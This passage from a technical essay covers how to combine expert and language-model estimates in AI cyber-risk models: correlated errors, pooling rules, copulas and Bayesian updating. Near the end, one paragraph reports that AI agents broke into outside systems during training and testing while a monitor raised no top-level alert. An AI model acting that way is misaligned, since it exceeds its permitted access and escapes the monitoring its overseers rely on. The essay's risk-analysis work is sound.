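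Researchers can measure shared errors only on questions with known answers. In *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, Wilson (2017) examined every study in the database that Cooke and his colleagues built. Correlations between different experts were more common than correlations between one expert's answers to different questions. In the studies where experts' errors were correlated, methods that allowed for the correlation produced better forecasts.

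*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between members of human crowds. Nine such people would be worth 5 independent forecasters at a correlation of 0.1 and 2.6 at 0.3. Specialists from one field who share a briefing are probably more correlated than a crowd, so for a panel like SaferAI's, two or three effective experts seems a more reasonable guess than nine.

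Hartley and French (2021), in *Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts*, look for groups of similar experts instead of estimating a correlation for each pair. They group experts by their answers to the seed questions, combine the judgments within each group, and then combine the results across groups. Fourteen experts on an Icelandic volcano formed three groups of four, with two experts each on their own. Ten experts on invasive carp in Lake Erie formed groups of six, three and one.

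An expert who is alone in a group counts for more than they would in a plain average. This is right if the expert has independent knowledge but wrong if they are mistaken, so Hartley and French also correct each expert's answers for errors on the seed questions. Another weakness of the sorting is that two experts who both know the right answers will also look alike. Compared with Cooke's performance weights, the method gave similar medians and wider ranges. On held-out questions, its ranges were better calibrated but less informative.

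Mathematical models can also share errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) compares models that forecast the spread of disease and finds a cluster of 14 with an average correlation of 0.86. By the formula, those 14 are equivalent to 1.15 independent models. Combining forecasts reduced the error by 34 percent relative to a simple baseline, whereas unbiased models with independent errors would have reduced it by 97 percent.

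### When to make the average more extreme

Shared errors are a reason to have less confidence in the experts' average. Making the average more extreme, by contrast, assumes that the experts hold different evidence. Satopää, Baron and colleagues proposed a version of this adjustment in 2014 that averages the forecasters' log odds and multiplies the result by a factor above 1.

How far to move the experts' average away from the baseline depends on how much their evidence overlaps. Suppose the baseline for access is 0.20, and each of nine experts has evidence that points to 0.60. Each expert gives the baseline three times as much weight as this evidence and so answers (3 × 0.20 + 0.60) / 4 = 0.30. If the nine pieces of evidence are independent, their combined weight should be three times that of the baseline, which gives 0.50. If all nine experts are relying on the same study, the right answer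 is still 0.30.

| Experts' evidence | Effective number | Chance of access | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for all nine | 1 | 0.30 | $27 million |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.35 | $31.5 million |
| Independent | 9 | 0.50 | $45 million |

The adjustment therefore suits experts who work apart and draw on different sources. It suits a panel much less once the experts have discussed the question, because each has heard the others' evidence and may already have allowed for it. Organizers of forecasting tournaments can choose the factor by checking past forecasts against outcomes, but an AI risk model has few outcomes to check against. In this example, the formula would also move the estimate the wrong way, because 0.30 is below 0.50.

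Multiplying likelihoods is the most dangerous way to combine experts' answers, because it treats each answer as new evidence. Suppose the question is whether a particular criminal group will start using a new AI system this year. The baseline is 20 percent, and nine experts each say 30 percent. Each answer multiplies the odds by 1.71, so all nine together raise the probability to 97 percent. If the nine experts were counted as 1.8 independent experts, the result would be 40 percent.

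### Recruiting the panel and recording sources

An analyst can do more about dependence when choosing the panel than afterward. Suppose the errors of experts from the same research community have a correlation of 0.7, and those of experts from different communities 0.2. Nine experts from one community are then worth 1.4 independent experts, three experts from different communities are worth 2.1, and three from each of those three communities are worth 2.5. A first expert from a new community, who may take more effort to find, therefore adds much more than a fourth from a familiar one.

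Experts should list the main sources behind each estimate. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyzes how shared information affects the combined answer. In the question about the criminal group, suppose two experts have read a report that doubles the odds, and each also has private evidence that raises the odds by half. Both answer 43 percent. Multiplying the effects of both experts' evidence gives 69 percent, but this counts the report twice. Counting it once gives 53 percent. An analyst who sees only the two answers can't tell which combined figure is right.

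IDEA requires experts to give estimates before the discussion, so their first answers are recorded before they influence one another. The final answers may be more accurate, but the first ones better show how much the experts disagree. The first answers still contain any error that came from the briefing.

If one group outnumbers another on the panel, the analyst can weight groups as well as individuals. Suppose seven network testers give an average of 0.40 for access and two academics give 0.20. Weighting all nine experts equally gives 0.36 and a yearly loss of $32 million. With the correlations above, the best weights give the testers 55 percent of the total instead of 78 percent, which lowers the loss to about $28 million. Since nobody knows the real correlations, the analyst should repeat the calculation with low and high values and report how much the result changes.

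### Panels of language models

A panel made up of copies of one language model is the extreme case. The copies have the same training and therefore many of the same mistakes, so the correlation between their errors can approach 1. The panel then provides little more information than one expert, however many personas the analyst adds. Running the model more often removes only the random variation between runs, so the 95 percent confidence intervals that *Scalable Delphi* gives for its panels' averages and medians don't account for any error that the personas share.

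Using different models helps only to a limited extent because they often make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the second follows from or contradicts the first. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more similar models would not raise this above about 2.6. The majority was right on 72 percent of questions, compared with about 94 percent if the models had erred independently. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with the 0.02 percent expected if their errors were independent.

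Models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than others, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. However, Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so a defensible reading that most people rejected would appear as a shared error. Kohli also estimates that ten people are worth four to six independent votes, but the test favors people because it doesn't count mistakes that most of them make.

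Better language models may make the problem of shared errors worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent, but a risk analyst has no answer key for identifying the best model.

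Forecasts show a similar pattern, although the evidence is harder to interpret. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was 0 or 1. All forecasters share the same outcome, so their errors can correlate even when nobody has misjudged anything. If three forecasters correctly give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads, their errors are identical on every toss. The models' misjudgments are therefore probably less correlated than their measured errors, and the measured correlations may not be comparable with the 0.1 to 0.3 for human crowds.

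These tests also used questions with definite answers. On open-ended quantities, such as the number of ransomware attempts, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 disagreed by a factor of 19, so their errors there can't be nearly identical. An analyst should still choose models partly by how rarely they fail together. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that the most accurate models make the best panel if their errors are independent, and argues that a more varied panel can do better if their errors are correlated.

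Adding a person may help more than adding another model, provided the weights account for shared errors. Suppose nine copies of a model make identical errors, and one human expert is equally accurate but errs independently. If the analyst weights all ten answers equally, the panel is equivalent to about 1.2 independent experts. Giving the human half the total weight raises this to 2.

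## Combining experts' answers before or after running the model

If every expert has answered every question, an analyst can average the answers at each node and run the model once, or run the model for each expert and average the totals. These procedures can give very different results, even when all the experts have the same weight. Suppose two experts give these probabilities for the extortion model:

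| | Access | Spread | Extortion | Attempt succeeds | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.216 | $64.8 million |
| Expert B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.006 | $1.8 million |
| Averaging each step first | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.060 | $18 million |
| Averaging the totals last | | | | 0.111 | $33.3 million |

Averaging last can also lower the estimate. Suppose A had answered 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, and B had answered 0.1, 0.8 and 0.6. The step averages are the same as before, so averaging first still gives $18 million, which is higher than either expert's own total ($10.8 million for A and $14.4 million for B). Averaging last gives a success probability of 0.042 and a loss of $12.6 million.

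A difference in definitions could easily cause this. If expert A counts any foothold as access and expert B counts only firm control of a machine, A will give a higher probability for access and a lower one for spreading. The two experts nearly agree about the total probability, but averaging their probabilities for each step separately hides that agreement.

### Why the order matters

For two steps, the gap between the results is exactly the covariance of the experts' answers, which measures whether experts who are high on one step are also high on the other:

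average of (access × spread) = average access × average spread + covariance

To find the covariance, the analyst multiplies each expert's differences from the two averages, then averages these products over the experts. In the table, A is 0.1 above the average for access and 0.3 above it for spreading, and B is below by the same amounts, so the covariance is 0.03. The chance of completing both steps is 0.10 if the analyst averages first and 0.13 if they average last. With the alternative answers, the covariance is −0.03 and averaging last gives 0.07. For a third step, the analyst treats the first two as one and applies the formula again. In the table, this gives 0.13 × 0.6 + 0.033 = 0.111.

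The gap can be much larger in long chains. Suppose one person gives 0.9 for each of the six steps in Carlsmith's argument about AI catastrophe and another gives 0.3 for each. Multiplying each person's answers gives 53 percent and 0.07 percent, which average to 27 percent. Averaging their answers at each step before multiplying gives about 5 percent.

Which figure is better depends on why the experts disagree. Averaging first is equivalent to averaging the totals of eight imaginary experts, one for each way of choosing A's or B's answer at every step. That makes sense if learning that A is right about access wouldn't change the analyst's view of whether A is right about spreading. But A's high answers might all come from one belief, such as that most companies have poor defenses. The six imaginary experts who mix A's and B's answers would then hold inconsistent views, and averaging last would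 be better. An analyst who thinks the two explanations are equally likely can take the midpoint, which is 0.0855, or about $25.7 million a year.

A third possibility is that A tends to give high numbers. Averaging last lets that bias compound through all three steps, whereas averaging first dilutes it. This is the best argument for averaging first when the experts' written reasons don't point to a shared belief behind their answers.

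To test whether experts who give high answers on one step tend to give high answers on others, an analyst can shuffle the answers to each question among the experts, recalculate the average total, and repeat this many times. If the real average is above nearly all the shuffled ones, they do. With nine experts, the test will detect only strong patterns, and it can't show whether they come from a belief that affects several of an expert's answers or from a habit of giving high or low numbers.

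### What averaging does to independence

When the analyst averages last, the combined model no longer has the average probability at each step. In the first example, the chance of spreading after access becomes 0.65 instead of 0.5. A successful break-in is evidence for Expert A, who considered one three times as likely as B did. A's view therefore deserves three-quarters of the weight at the next step, and 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. An attack that has also spread favors A by 12 to 1, which raises the chance of extortion to 0.854. Multiplying the three figures gives the same total as before:

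0.20 × 0.65 × 0.854 = 0.111

An analyst who needs a single table for each node can use these reweighted figures and still get the result of averaging last.

Averaging can also create a dependence that neither expert believes in. Suppose experts A and B agree that attacks on two unrelated companies are independent, but A gives each attack a 0.30 chance of gaining access and B gives each 0.10. A then puts the chance that both succeed at 0.09 and B puts it at 0.01, for an average of 0.05. If the attacks were independent and each had the average probability of 0.20, the chance that both succeed would be 0.04. The extra 0.01 is reasonable, because the analyst doesn't know which expert is right, and one break-in makes A's higher figure more credible for the other company too.

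*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) describes a 1987 proof by Christian Genest and Carl Wagner about pooling rules under which the relative probability of two outcomes depends only on what the experts think of those two. If there are at least five possible outcomes, the only such rule that preserves every independence the experts agree on is to copy one expert and ignore the rest. Pennock and Wellman consider this a compelling case against requiring a pooling rule to preserve independence.

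### Why geometric means don't solve the problem

Geometric means seem to give the same result whether the experts' answers are combined before or after running the model. For the experts in the table, the geometric mean (the square root of the product of their answers) is 0.173 for access, 0.4 for spreading and 0.520 for extortion, which multiply to 0.036. The geometric mean of their totals, 0.216 and 0.006, is also 0.036. Both orders give $10.8 million a year.

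However, these figures are not proper probabilities. The geometric mean of the experts' chances of failing to gain access is 0.794, and 0.173 and 0.794 add up to only 0.967. The logarithmic pool rescales them to sum to 1, but then it matters again whether pooling comes before or after running the model. Pooling each step first gives 0.059 and $17.8 million, while pooling the totals gives 0.039 and $11.8 million.

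Taking the geometric mean causes a worse problem when paths branch. Suppose attackers gain access either by deceiving an employee or through a software flaw, and never by both in the same attempt. One expert gives these routes probabilities of 0.20 and 0.02, and the other gives 0.02 and 0.20, so both put the total chance of access at 0.22. The geometric mean for each route is 0.063, which makes the total 0.126. Rescaling so that the two routes and failure add up to 1 raises this only to 0.14, still well below the 0.22 on which the experts agree. A plain average gives 0.11 for each route and keeps the agreed total of 0.22.

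The logarithmic pool keeps the advantage Colson and Cooke mention: experts can update on new evidence before or after pooling and get the same result. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, call such rules "externally Bayesian." Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that the logarithmic pool is the only such rule under certain technical conditions. The linear pool lacks this property, but its probabilities for separate routes to an outcome add up to its probability for the outcome. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that no formula can have both properties, though Pennock and Wellman's version of the theorem makes an exception for a formula that copies one expert's answers.

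Some statisticians think these conflicts matter less than they seem to, because a pooled distribution is nobody's actual belief and so need not behave like one person's. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning*, Dennis Lindley made this argument, as did Genest and Zidek (1986) in *Combining Probability Distributions*. An analyst still has to give a regulator one figure for the expected loss, and averaging the experts' totals is the natural choice if each expert is equally likely to be right about the whole chain.

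### Combining whole networks

Pennock and Wellman extend these results to networks. They show that if all the experts draw the same diagram, and an analyst keeps it and averages each probability table separately, the result can depend on the direction of the arrows. Many modelers assume that this procedure is sound. In the paper's example, two experts each have a network with an arrow from one event to another. Averaging the tables gives a probability of 0.30 that both events happen. If the experts reverse the arrow and recalculate their tables, without changing any of their beliefs, the same procedure gives 0.333. Averaging the experts' own probabilities that both events happen gives 0.36 in either case.

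They also prove that changing the averaging formula doesn't remove this inconsistency. Every rule that combines the experts' answers one table at a time has it, unless the rule copies one expert or fails to reproduce the experts' view when they all agree.

The direction of the arrows is a smaller worry for an attack model, because attackers gain access before they spread and experts would all draw the arrow that way. *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018) describes a method for causal networks that combines the experts' diagrams into one, then pools table by table. But a fixed direction doesn't remove the covariance, so this method would still give $18 million instead of $33.3 million for the experts in the table.

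The logarithmic pool is better at preserving a diagram that the experts share, if the analyst applies it to the whole network. When the experts agree that a node is independent of all the others once its neighbors are known, the pooled model keeps that independence. *Knowledge Combination in Graphical Multiagent Model* (2012) uses this pool for that reason. However, Pennock and Wellman show that the pool can fail to preserve the shared diagram when two independent causes have a common effect.

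Suppose two experts agree that next year's AI system has a 0.5 chance of being able to find software flaws and, independently, a 0.5 chance of being able to exploit them. Each therefore gives a 0.25 chance that it can do both. They also agree that attackers' chance of access is 0.1 if the system lacks either ability. If it has both, one expert says 0.9 and the other still says 0.1. The logarithmic pool of their networks lowers the chance that the system has both abilities from 0.25 to 0.17. This pooling reduces the probability of situations whose consequences the experts disagree about, which are often the dangerous situations in a risk model. Pennock and Wellman do not claim that the logarithmic pool is the best rule.

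### SaferAI's method of sampling by expert

SaferAI combines the experts' answers after running the model, using random sampling. A computer picks one of the nine experts with equal probability. It draws a value for every factor from that expert's fitted distributions at the chosen level of AI capability, then multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. It repeats this many times and pools the results. Murray and colleagues draw all the factors in each run from the same expert to keep the correlations between that expert's answers.

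If the program used only the best guesses of A and B in the table, half the draws would give $64.8 million and half $1.8 million, for a mean of $33.3 million. An analyst who keeps the draws can see that the experts disagree and that A's answers account for 97 percent of the expected loss. Averaging the experts' answers at each step before running the model would have produced $18 million, with no sign of the disagreement.

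In SaferAI's human panel, the mean total risk was above the 75th percentile of the draws, so a minority of high draws accounted for much of the expected harm. A few experts may have given high estimates for many factors, or individual experts may have given very skewed ranges. Comparing the nine experts' separate means would show which explanation is right.

Murray and colleagues treat the experts' best guesses as most likely values, and they also warn against averaging them. The average of several most likely values is not the mean, median or most likely value of the combined distribution.

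Sampling by expert leaves out dependence within a single expert's uncertainty, because once the program has picked an expert and a capability level, it draws each factor separately. An expert who is unsure how good companies' defenses are should have correlated uncertainty about access and spreading. The covariance formula applies to this uncertainty just as it does to disagreement between experts. If one expert thought A's and B's sets of answers equally likely, that expert's mean would be $33.3 million, but drawing each step separately would give $18 million.

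### When different panels answered different questions

Averaging after running the model is impossible if no expert answered every question. For example, two network testers might give the figures in the table for access and spreading, while two ransom negotiators give 0.9 and 0.3 for extortion. The analyst can multiply each tester's two answers to get 0.24 and 0.02 for completing both steps, but doesn't know which negotiator's answer to pair with which tester's.

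| How the analyst pairs the experts | Attempt succeeds | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| High with high, low with low | 0.111 | $33.3 million |
| Every tester with every negotiator | 0.078 | $23.4 million |
| High with low | 0.045 | $13.5 million |

Pairing each expert on one panel with each expert on the other assumes that the two panels' disagreements are unrelated. This is a reasonable default, but the analyst should also report the other two figures, $13.5 million and $33.3 million, as limits. If the decision is the same at both, the analyst doesn't need to investigate whether the disagreements are related.

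If the decision does depend on the pairing, the analyst can look for a belief that would affect both panels' answers, such as how many companies have good backups and separate their networks into sections. Both panels can then give estimates for a world in which most companies do and for one in which few do. People who know about companies' defenses estimate the probability of each world. The analyst runs the model once for each world, so that high estimates for spreading go with high estimates for extortion, and then averages the two results, weighted by those probabilities. A few generalists who answer every question can provide a rough check on the link between the two panels' answers.

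The same difficulty arises with a single panel if the analyst weights experts differently at different nodes. An analyst who draws a whole chain from one expert can't give that expert a high weight for access and a low one for losses. Faria and Smith's pooling rules for networks let the weights vary with each panel member's expertise. The analyst then has to add any correlation between the nodes separately.

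### Parameters that share a cause

Parameters can also vary together because something in the world affects them all. Jackson and colleagues give the example of FAIR, a framework that breaks cyber risk into the frequency of attacks, the target's vulnerability and the size of the loss. Models in this style often treat the three as independent or only weakly correlated, but a more capable AI system could raise all three at once.

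Suppose next year's system is equally likely to be weak or strong:

| | Weak system | Strong system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 400 | 300 |
| Chance of access | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Chance of spreading | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Chance of extortion | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Loss per success | $1.5 million | $2.5 million | $2 million |

The yearly loss is $18 million with the weak system and $245 million with the strong one, so the expected loss is $131.5 million. A model that uses the averages in the last column gives $82 million. Nobody disagrees in this example, so the error comes entirely from averaging the inputs before multiplying them.

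The remedy is to make AI capability a parent of all five parameters, as in SaferAI's networks, so that each run of the model uses either the weak column or the strong one throughout. If a test score is known, the analyst can fix it; if not, the analyst can give each possible score a probability. Because some factors depend on Cybench and others on BountyBench, an analyst who knows neither score must also model the two as correlated. Otherwise, some runs would combine a top score on one test with a very low score on the other.

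Other shared causes, such as attackers' skill and the quality of companies' defenses, would each need their own node. If SaferAI added a skill node with two states to its ransomware model, and skill affected every factor, each expert would have to give 100 estimates instead of 50.

When a model includes safeguards, ignoring a shared cause can also make a system look safer or less safe than it is. Suppose each of two monitoring tools misses 10 percent of attacks. If their misses are independent, 1 percent of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10 percent do. Murray and colleagues mention a similar problem with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Attempts to quantify them often assume that the supporting claims are independent. If ten independent claims each have a probability of 0.95, the probability that all of them are true is 0.60. If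 all ten depend on one test and are either all true or all false, that probability is 0.95.

### Copulas

A copula makes parameters vary together without modeling the cause. It links the parameters' percentiles and leaves each parameter's distribution unchanged. To link two parameters with a normal copula, the most common kind, a computer draws two correlated numbers from bell curves and converts each into a percentile. It then takes the value at that percentile of the expert's distribution for each parameter. If the correlation is positive, a draw with many attempts will usually also have a high chance of access.

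Suppose an expert's distribution for attempts has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, and the distribution for access has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10. If the two are uncorrelated, the expected number of attackers who gain access is 40. A correlation of 0.5 adds a covariance of 0.5 × 100 × 0.10 = 5, which raises the number to 45 and the yearly loss from $18 million to $20.25 million. The effect of one correlated pair is modest, but five parameters form ten pairs. If every parameter had this relative uncertainty and every pair this correlation, the expected loss would more than double.

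| | Common parent node | Copula |
|---|---|---|
| What experts estimate | Each parameter's value in every state of the cause | The strength of the link between each pair |
| Does the model name the cause? | Yes | No |
| When the analyst learns the state of the cause | All the linked parameters change | The analyst has to revise the parameters by hand |
| Main weakness | Leaves out causes without a node | Experts find correlations hard to judge |

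A parent node is the better choice for AI capability, because the analyst will want to update the model when evaluators measure it. A copula suits the remaining dependence, which comes from causes that nobody can define or measure. An analyst can use both by setting the capability level and then applying a copula within each expert's draws. The copula's correlations should then describe only the dependence that remains at a fixed capability level, or the model will count the effect of capability twice.

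The choice of copula matters most for extreme outcomes. Suppose two parameters each have a 1 in 100 chance of a very bad value. If they are independent, the chance that both are very bad is 1 in 10,000. A normal copula with a correlation of 0.5 raises that to about 1 in 775. But if the same event causes both bad values, the chance is 1 in 100, which can happen even when the overall correlation is only 0.5. Analysts who are worried about a particular disaster should therefore model it as a cause of both values instead of relying on a correlation.

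### Asking experts about dependence

Data on how parameters vary together are even scarcer than data on the parameters themselves, so the correlations usually have to come from experts too. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, review the research on how to obtain them. Few people have a feel for what a correlation of 0.5 means, so an analyst can ask about a probability instead: "Suppose you learned that the number of attempts was above your median. How likely is it that the chance of access is also above your median?" An answer of one-half means no correlation. For a normal copula, this formula converts any other answer, P, into a correlation:

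correlation = sin(180° × (P − 0.5))

An expert who answers two-thirds implies a correlation of sin(30°), or 0.5. The analyst can check this by asking the expert for a new best guess of access if there turned out to be 300 attempts. Studies that Hanea and Nane cite suggest that experts who are good at giving ranges may not be good at these questions.

Asking for the correlation between every pair of parameters in a ten-parameter model would take 45 questions, almost as many as SaferAI's whole ransomware questionnaire. If the correlations differed between five capability levels, it would take 225. The answers also have to be consistent. If access has a correlation of 0.9 with both attempts and spreading, the correlation between attempts and spreading must be at least 0.62. An expert who judges 45 pairs one at a time could easily give inconsistent answers, and the computer could not then sample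 the parameters' values.

Analysts can reduce the work by asking experts how strongly each parameter depends on a single underlying cause, such as attackers' skill. The correlation between any two parameters is then the product of their correlations with that cause. If access has a correlation of 0.8 with skill and spreading has 0.7, their correlation with each other is 0.56. For ten parameters, this takes ten questions instead of 45, and the answers can't contradict one another. The method misses correlations that come from other causes, such as a police campaign that reduces the number of attempts and makes victims less willing to pay.

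The analyst can shorten the list further by running the model twice, first with every correlation set to zero and then with every correlation set to a high value such as 0.8. If the decision is the same both times, the experts don't need to answer questions about dependence. If it changes, the analyst can raise one pair's correlation at a time and ask only about the pairs that change the total most, which will usually be those with the widest ranges.

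## Updating expert estimates with few incidents and tests

New evidence arrives after the experts have given their estimates, as evaluators run trials, developers report incidents, and years pass without a disaster. Asking the panel again each time would take weeks. Bayesian updating is quicker because it treats the experts' distribution as a prior and combines it with the new data by formula. But with only a handful of trials or incidents, the result depends mostly on how much weight the analyst gives the experts relative to the data.

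### Adding trials to a prior

Suppose the panel's distribution for access is a beta distribution with an alpha of 4 and a beta of 16, or Beta(4, 16) for short. In an update, alpha works like a number of past successes and beta like a number of past failures. This prior therefore has a mean of 4/20 = 0.20 and counts as 20 observations. If testers then make ten attempts and gain access in six, the analyst adds the new counts to the old ones:

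new mean = (4 + 6) / (20 + 10) = 0.33

The expected loss rises from $18 million to $30 million a year. This calculation uses Nafar and colleagues' formula for combining language models' estimates with data, with a weight of 20.

The figure of 20 observations comes from the width of the experts' ranges. Nobody asked them for that number directly. A panel with the same mean but much narrower ranges might have produced Beta(40, 160), which counts as 200 observations, and the same ten trials would have moved the mean only to 0.22. Experts' ranges tend to be too narrow, so new data usually moves their priors less than it should.

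The analyst should also check how surprising the data are before adding them. Under Beta(4, 16), six or more successes in ten trials had a probability of only about 2 percent. The formula combines the experts' estimate with the trial results anyway, and the new distribution is about as wide as the old one, so the conflict isn't visible in the output. Either the experts were wrong or the trials were easier than real attacks.

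Some rows of a probability table receive far more data than others. Nafar and colleagues found that a language model's prior still helped after 1,000 samples, because unlikely combinations of parent values rarely appeared in the data. In an AI risk model, the rows for the most capable systems matter most to a regulator but have the least data.

### Counting a trial as less than a real attempt

Ten attempts on a practice network are not ten criminal attacks. A power prior allows for this by raising the likelihood of the less relevant data (their probability at each possible value of the parameter) to a power between 0 and 1. For successes and failures, that simply multiplies both counts by the power, as *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* explains. With a factor of 0.3, six successes and four failures become 1.8 and 1.2:

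new mean = (4 + 1.8) / (20 + 3) = 0.25

| Factor | Ten trials count as | Chance of access | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | $18 million |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.22 | $20 million |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.25 | $23 million |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.28 | $25 million |
| 1 | 10 | 0.33 | $30 million |

Medical statisticians use power priors to include patients from earlier studies in a new one while giving the earlier data less weight. *The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* gives two reasons for this discount. A very large old dataset could swamp a small current one, and the two samples may differ. According to *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*, the main criticism of power priors is that the discount factor is hard to choose.

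Statisticians have tried to estimate the discounting factor from the data, with awkward results. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proved that for a common class of models the estimated factor shrinks to zero as the data grow if the two datasets differ at all. Even if they agree perfectly, the factor doesn't settle at 1, as *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) also shows for normal and yes-or-no data. AI risk modelers have a more basic problem because they usually have no set of real attacks with the same AI system to compare the trials with.

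An analyst can instead justify the factor by estimating how far success rates in trials typically are from rates in real attacks. Call this the gap, and let p be the chance of success and n the number of trials. Roughly:

effective trials = n / (1 + n × gap² / (p × (1 − p)))

With a p of 0.20 and a gap of 0.20, ten trials count as 2.9 real attacks, about the same as with a fixed factor of 0.3. But 100 trials count as only 3.8, and 1,000 count as 4.0, while the fixed factor would count 1,000 as 300. Evaluators can reach such numbers because they can run an AI system on a practice network thousands of times. The analyst could estimate the gap from older techniques for which both rates are available, such as those found in both security firms' test attacks and incident records.

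Discounting a trial result reduces how far it moves the estimate but doesn't correct the direction. If the practice network had no staff watching for intruders, and experts think such staff would have stopped half of the successes, the analyst should first reduce six successes to three. With the factor of 0.3, the estimate then moves only to 0.21. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* suggests repeating the analysis with several fixed values of the factor. In the table above, the choice of factor would matter to a regulator with a limit of $22 million but not to one with a limit of $35 million.

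### Events that have not happened

The worst outcomes in a risk model are events that nobody has seen. Analysts usually describe how often such an event happens with a Poisson distribution, which applies when events occur independently at a constant average rate. The matching prior for the rate is a gamma distribution. Gamma(0.5, 5) works like a record of half an event in five years, so its mean is 0.1 events a year. Updating adds the new events to the first number and the new years to the second:

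new mean = (0.5 + events) / (5 + years × share of events reported)

Suppose the event is an attack that shuts down a whole industry and costs $1 billion. After three years without such an attack, the expected rate falls to 0.5/8 = 0.063 a year, and the expected annual loss falls from $100 million to $63 million. If only half of such attacks would become public, the three years count as one and a half, and the rate falls only to 0.077.

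With so little data, the prior's shape largely decides the answer. All four priors below have a mean of 0.1.

| Prior | After three years with no event | After three years with one event |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma(0.1, 1) | 0.025 | 0.28 |
| Gamma(0.5, 5) | 0.063 | 0.19 |
| Gamma(2, 20) | 0.087 | 0.13 |
| Gamma(10, 100) | 0.097 | 0.11 |

If an expert gives only a best estimate of 0.1, the analyst can't tell which row applies, but can find out by asking, "What would your estimate be after three more years without such an attack?" An answer of 0.08 implies that the expert's prior is Gamma(1.2, 12), which carries as much weight as 12 years of observation.

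A period without incidents can rule out high rates but does little to distinguish between low ones. Three years without an incident would have a probability of only 5 percent if the true rate were one a year, 74 percent if it were 0.1 and 97 percent if it were 0.01. Those three years would therefore shift the odds between the two lower rates by a factor of only 1.3. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on that risk. The limit is loose, because thirty years without an epidemic of this kind would exclude only rates above about 10 percent a year, whereas Righetti's estimates are 0.15 percent without the AI capabilities and about 1 percent with them. Years before attackers had capable AI also provide no evidence about the second estimate.

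A count of zero also covers only what was monitored. AINews reports that when OpenAI used its GPT-5.4 model to monitor its own AI agents, there were about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest level of severity. OpenAI later found that agents had broken into outside systems during training and testing. It has since extended its monitoring to all training and testing runs (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*), so the earlier zero probably provided no evidence about many of those runs.

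### Letting data reweight the experts

If experts disagree, new data can change their weights as well as their estimates. Each expert's new weight is proportional to the old weight times the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data under the expert's whole prior distribution. The table shows three experts who start with equal weights and then see six successes in ten trials.

| Expert's prior | Mean before | Probability of six in ten | New weight | Mean after |
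|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(40, 160) | 0.20 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 0.22 |
| Beta(4, 16) | 0.20 | 1.6% | 11.6% | 0.33 |
| Beta(8, 12) | 0.40 | 11.7% | 83.7% | 0.47 |

The pooled chance of access rises from 0.27 to 0.44, and the yearly loss rises from $24 million to $40 million. Updating each expert's estimate but keeping the weights equal would give a yearly loss of $31 million. The two experts with a mean of 0.20 are equally far from the result, but the one with the narrow range ends up with less than half the other's weight.

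Each surprise multiplies the penalty for overconfidence. Suppose two experts start with equal weight, and one gave each of three surprises a probability of 1 percent while the other gave each 10 percent. The first expert's share of their combined weight falls from 50 percent to 9 percent after one surprise, 1 percent after two and 0.1 percent after three. This is too harsh if one advance in AI caused all three surprises, and Cooke's performance weights have the same problem.

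The discount for trials helps here too. With a factor of 0.3, the expert with Beta(8, 12) gets 54 percent of the weight instead of 84 percent, and the yearly loss is $30 million. An analyst can also mix a small share of a flat distribution into every expert's prior, so that no prior gives any result a probability near zero.

Jackson and colleagues suggest combining whole risk models in a similar way. They cite weather forecasting, where weighting models by their past performance has produced well-calibrated forecasts. But weather forecasters can check their models against new observations every day, while an AI risk model might get one relevant trial a year.

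If the analyst samples all of an expert's answers together, as SaferAI does, ten trials of access would also raise the weight of the favored expert's loss estimates, even though accuracy about break-ins is little evidence of accuracy about losses. The analyst can avoid this by applying the new weights only to access and closely related steps.

### What the available evidence counts

Before using any of these formulas, the analyst has to work out what is being counted in each piece of evidence. The table lists the main sources of evidence on AI risk.

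| Evidence | Node it could inform | Denominator | How cases get in | Could the experts have used it already? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | How often incidents happen | Usually missing | Somebody reported them publicly | Usually |
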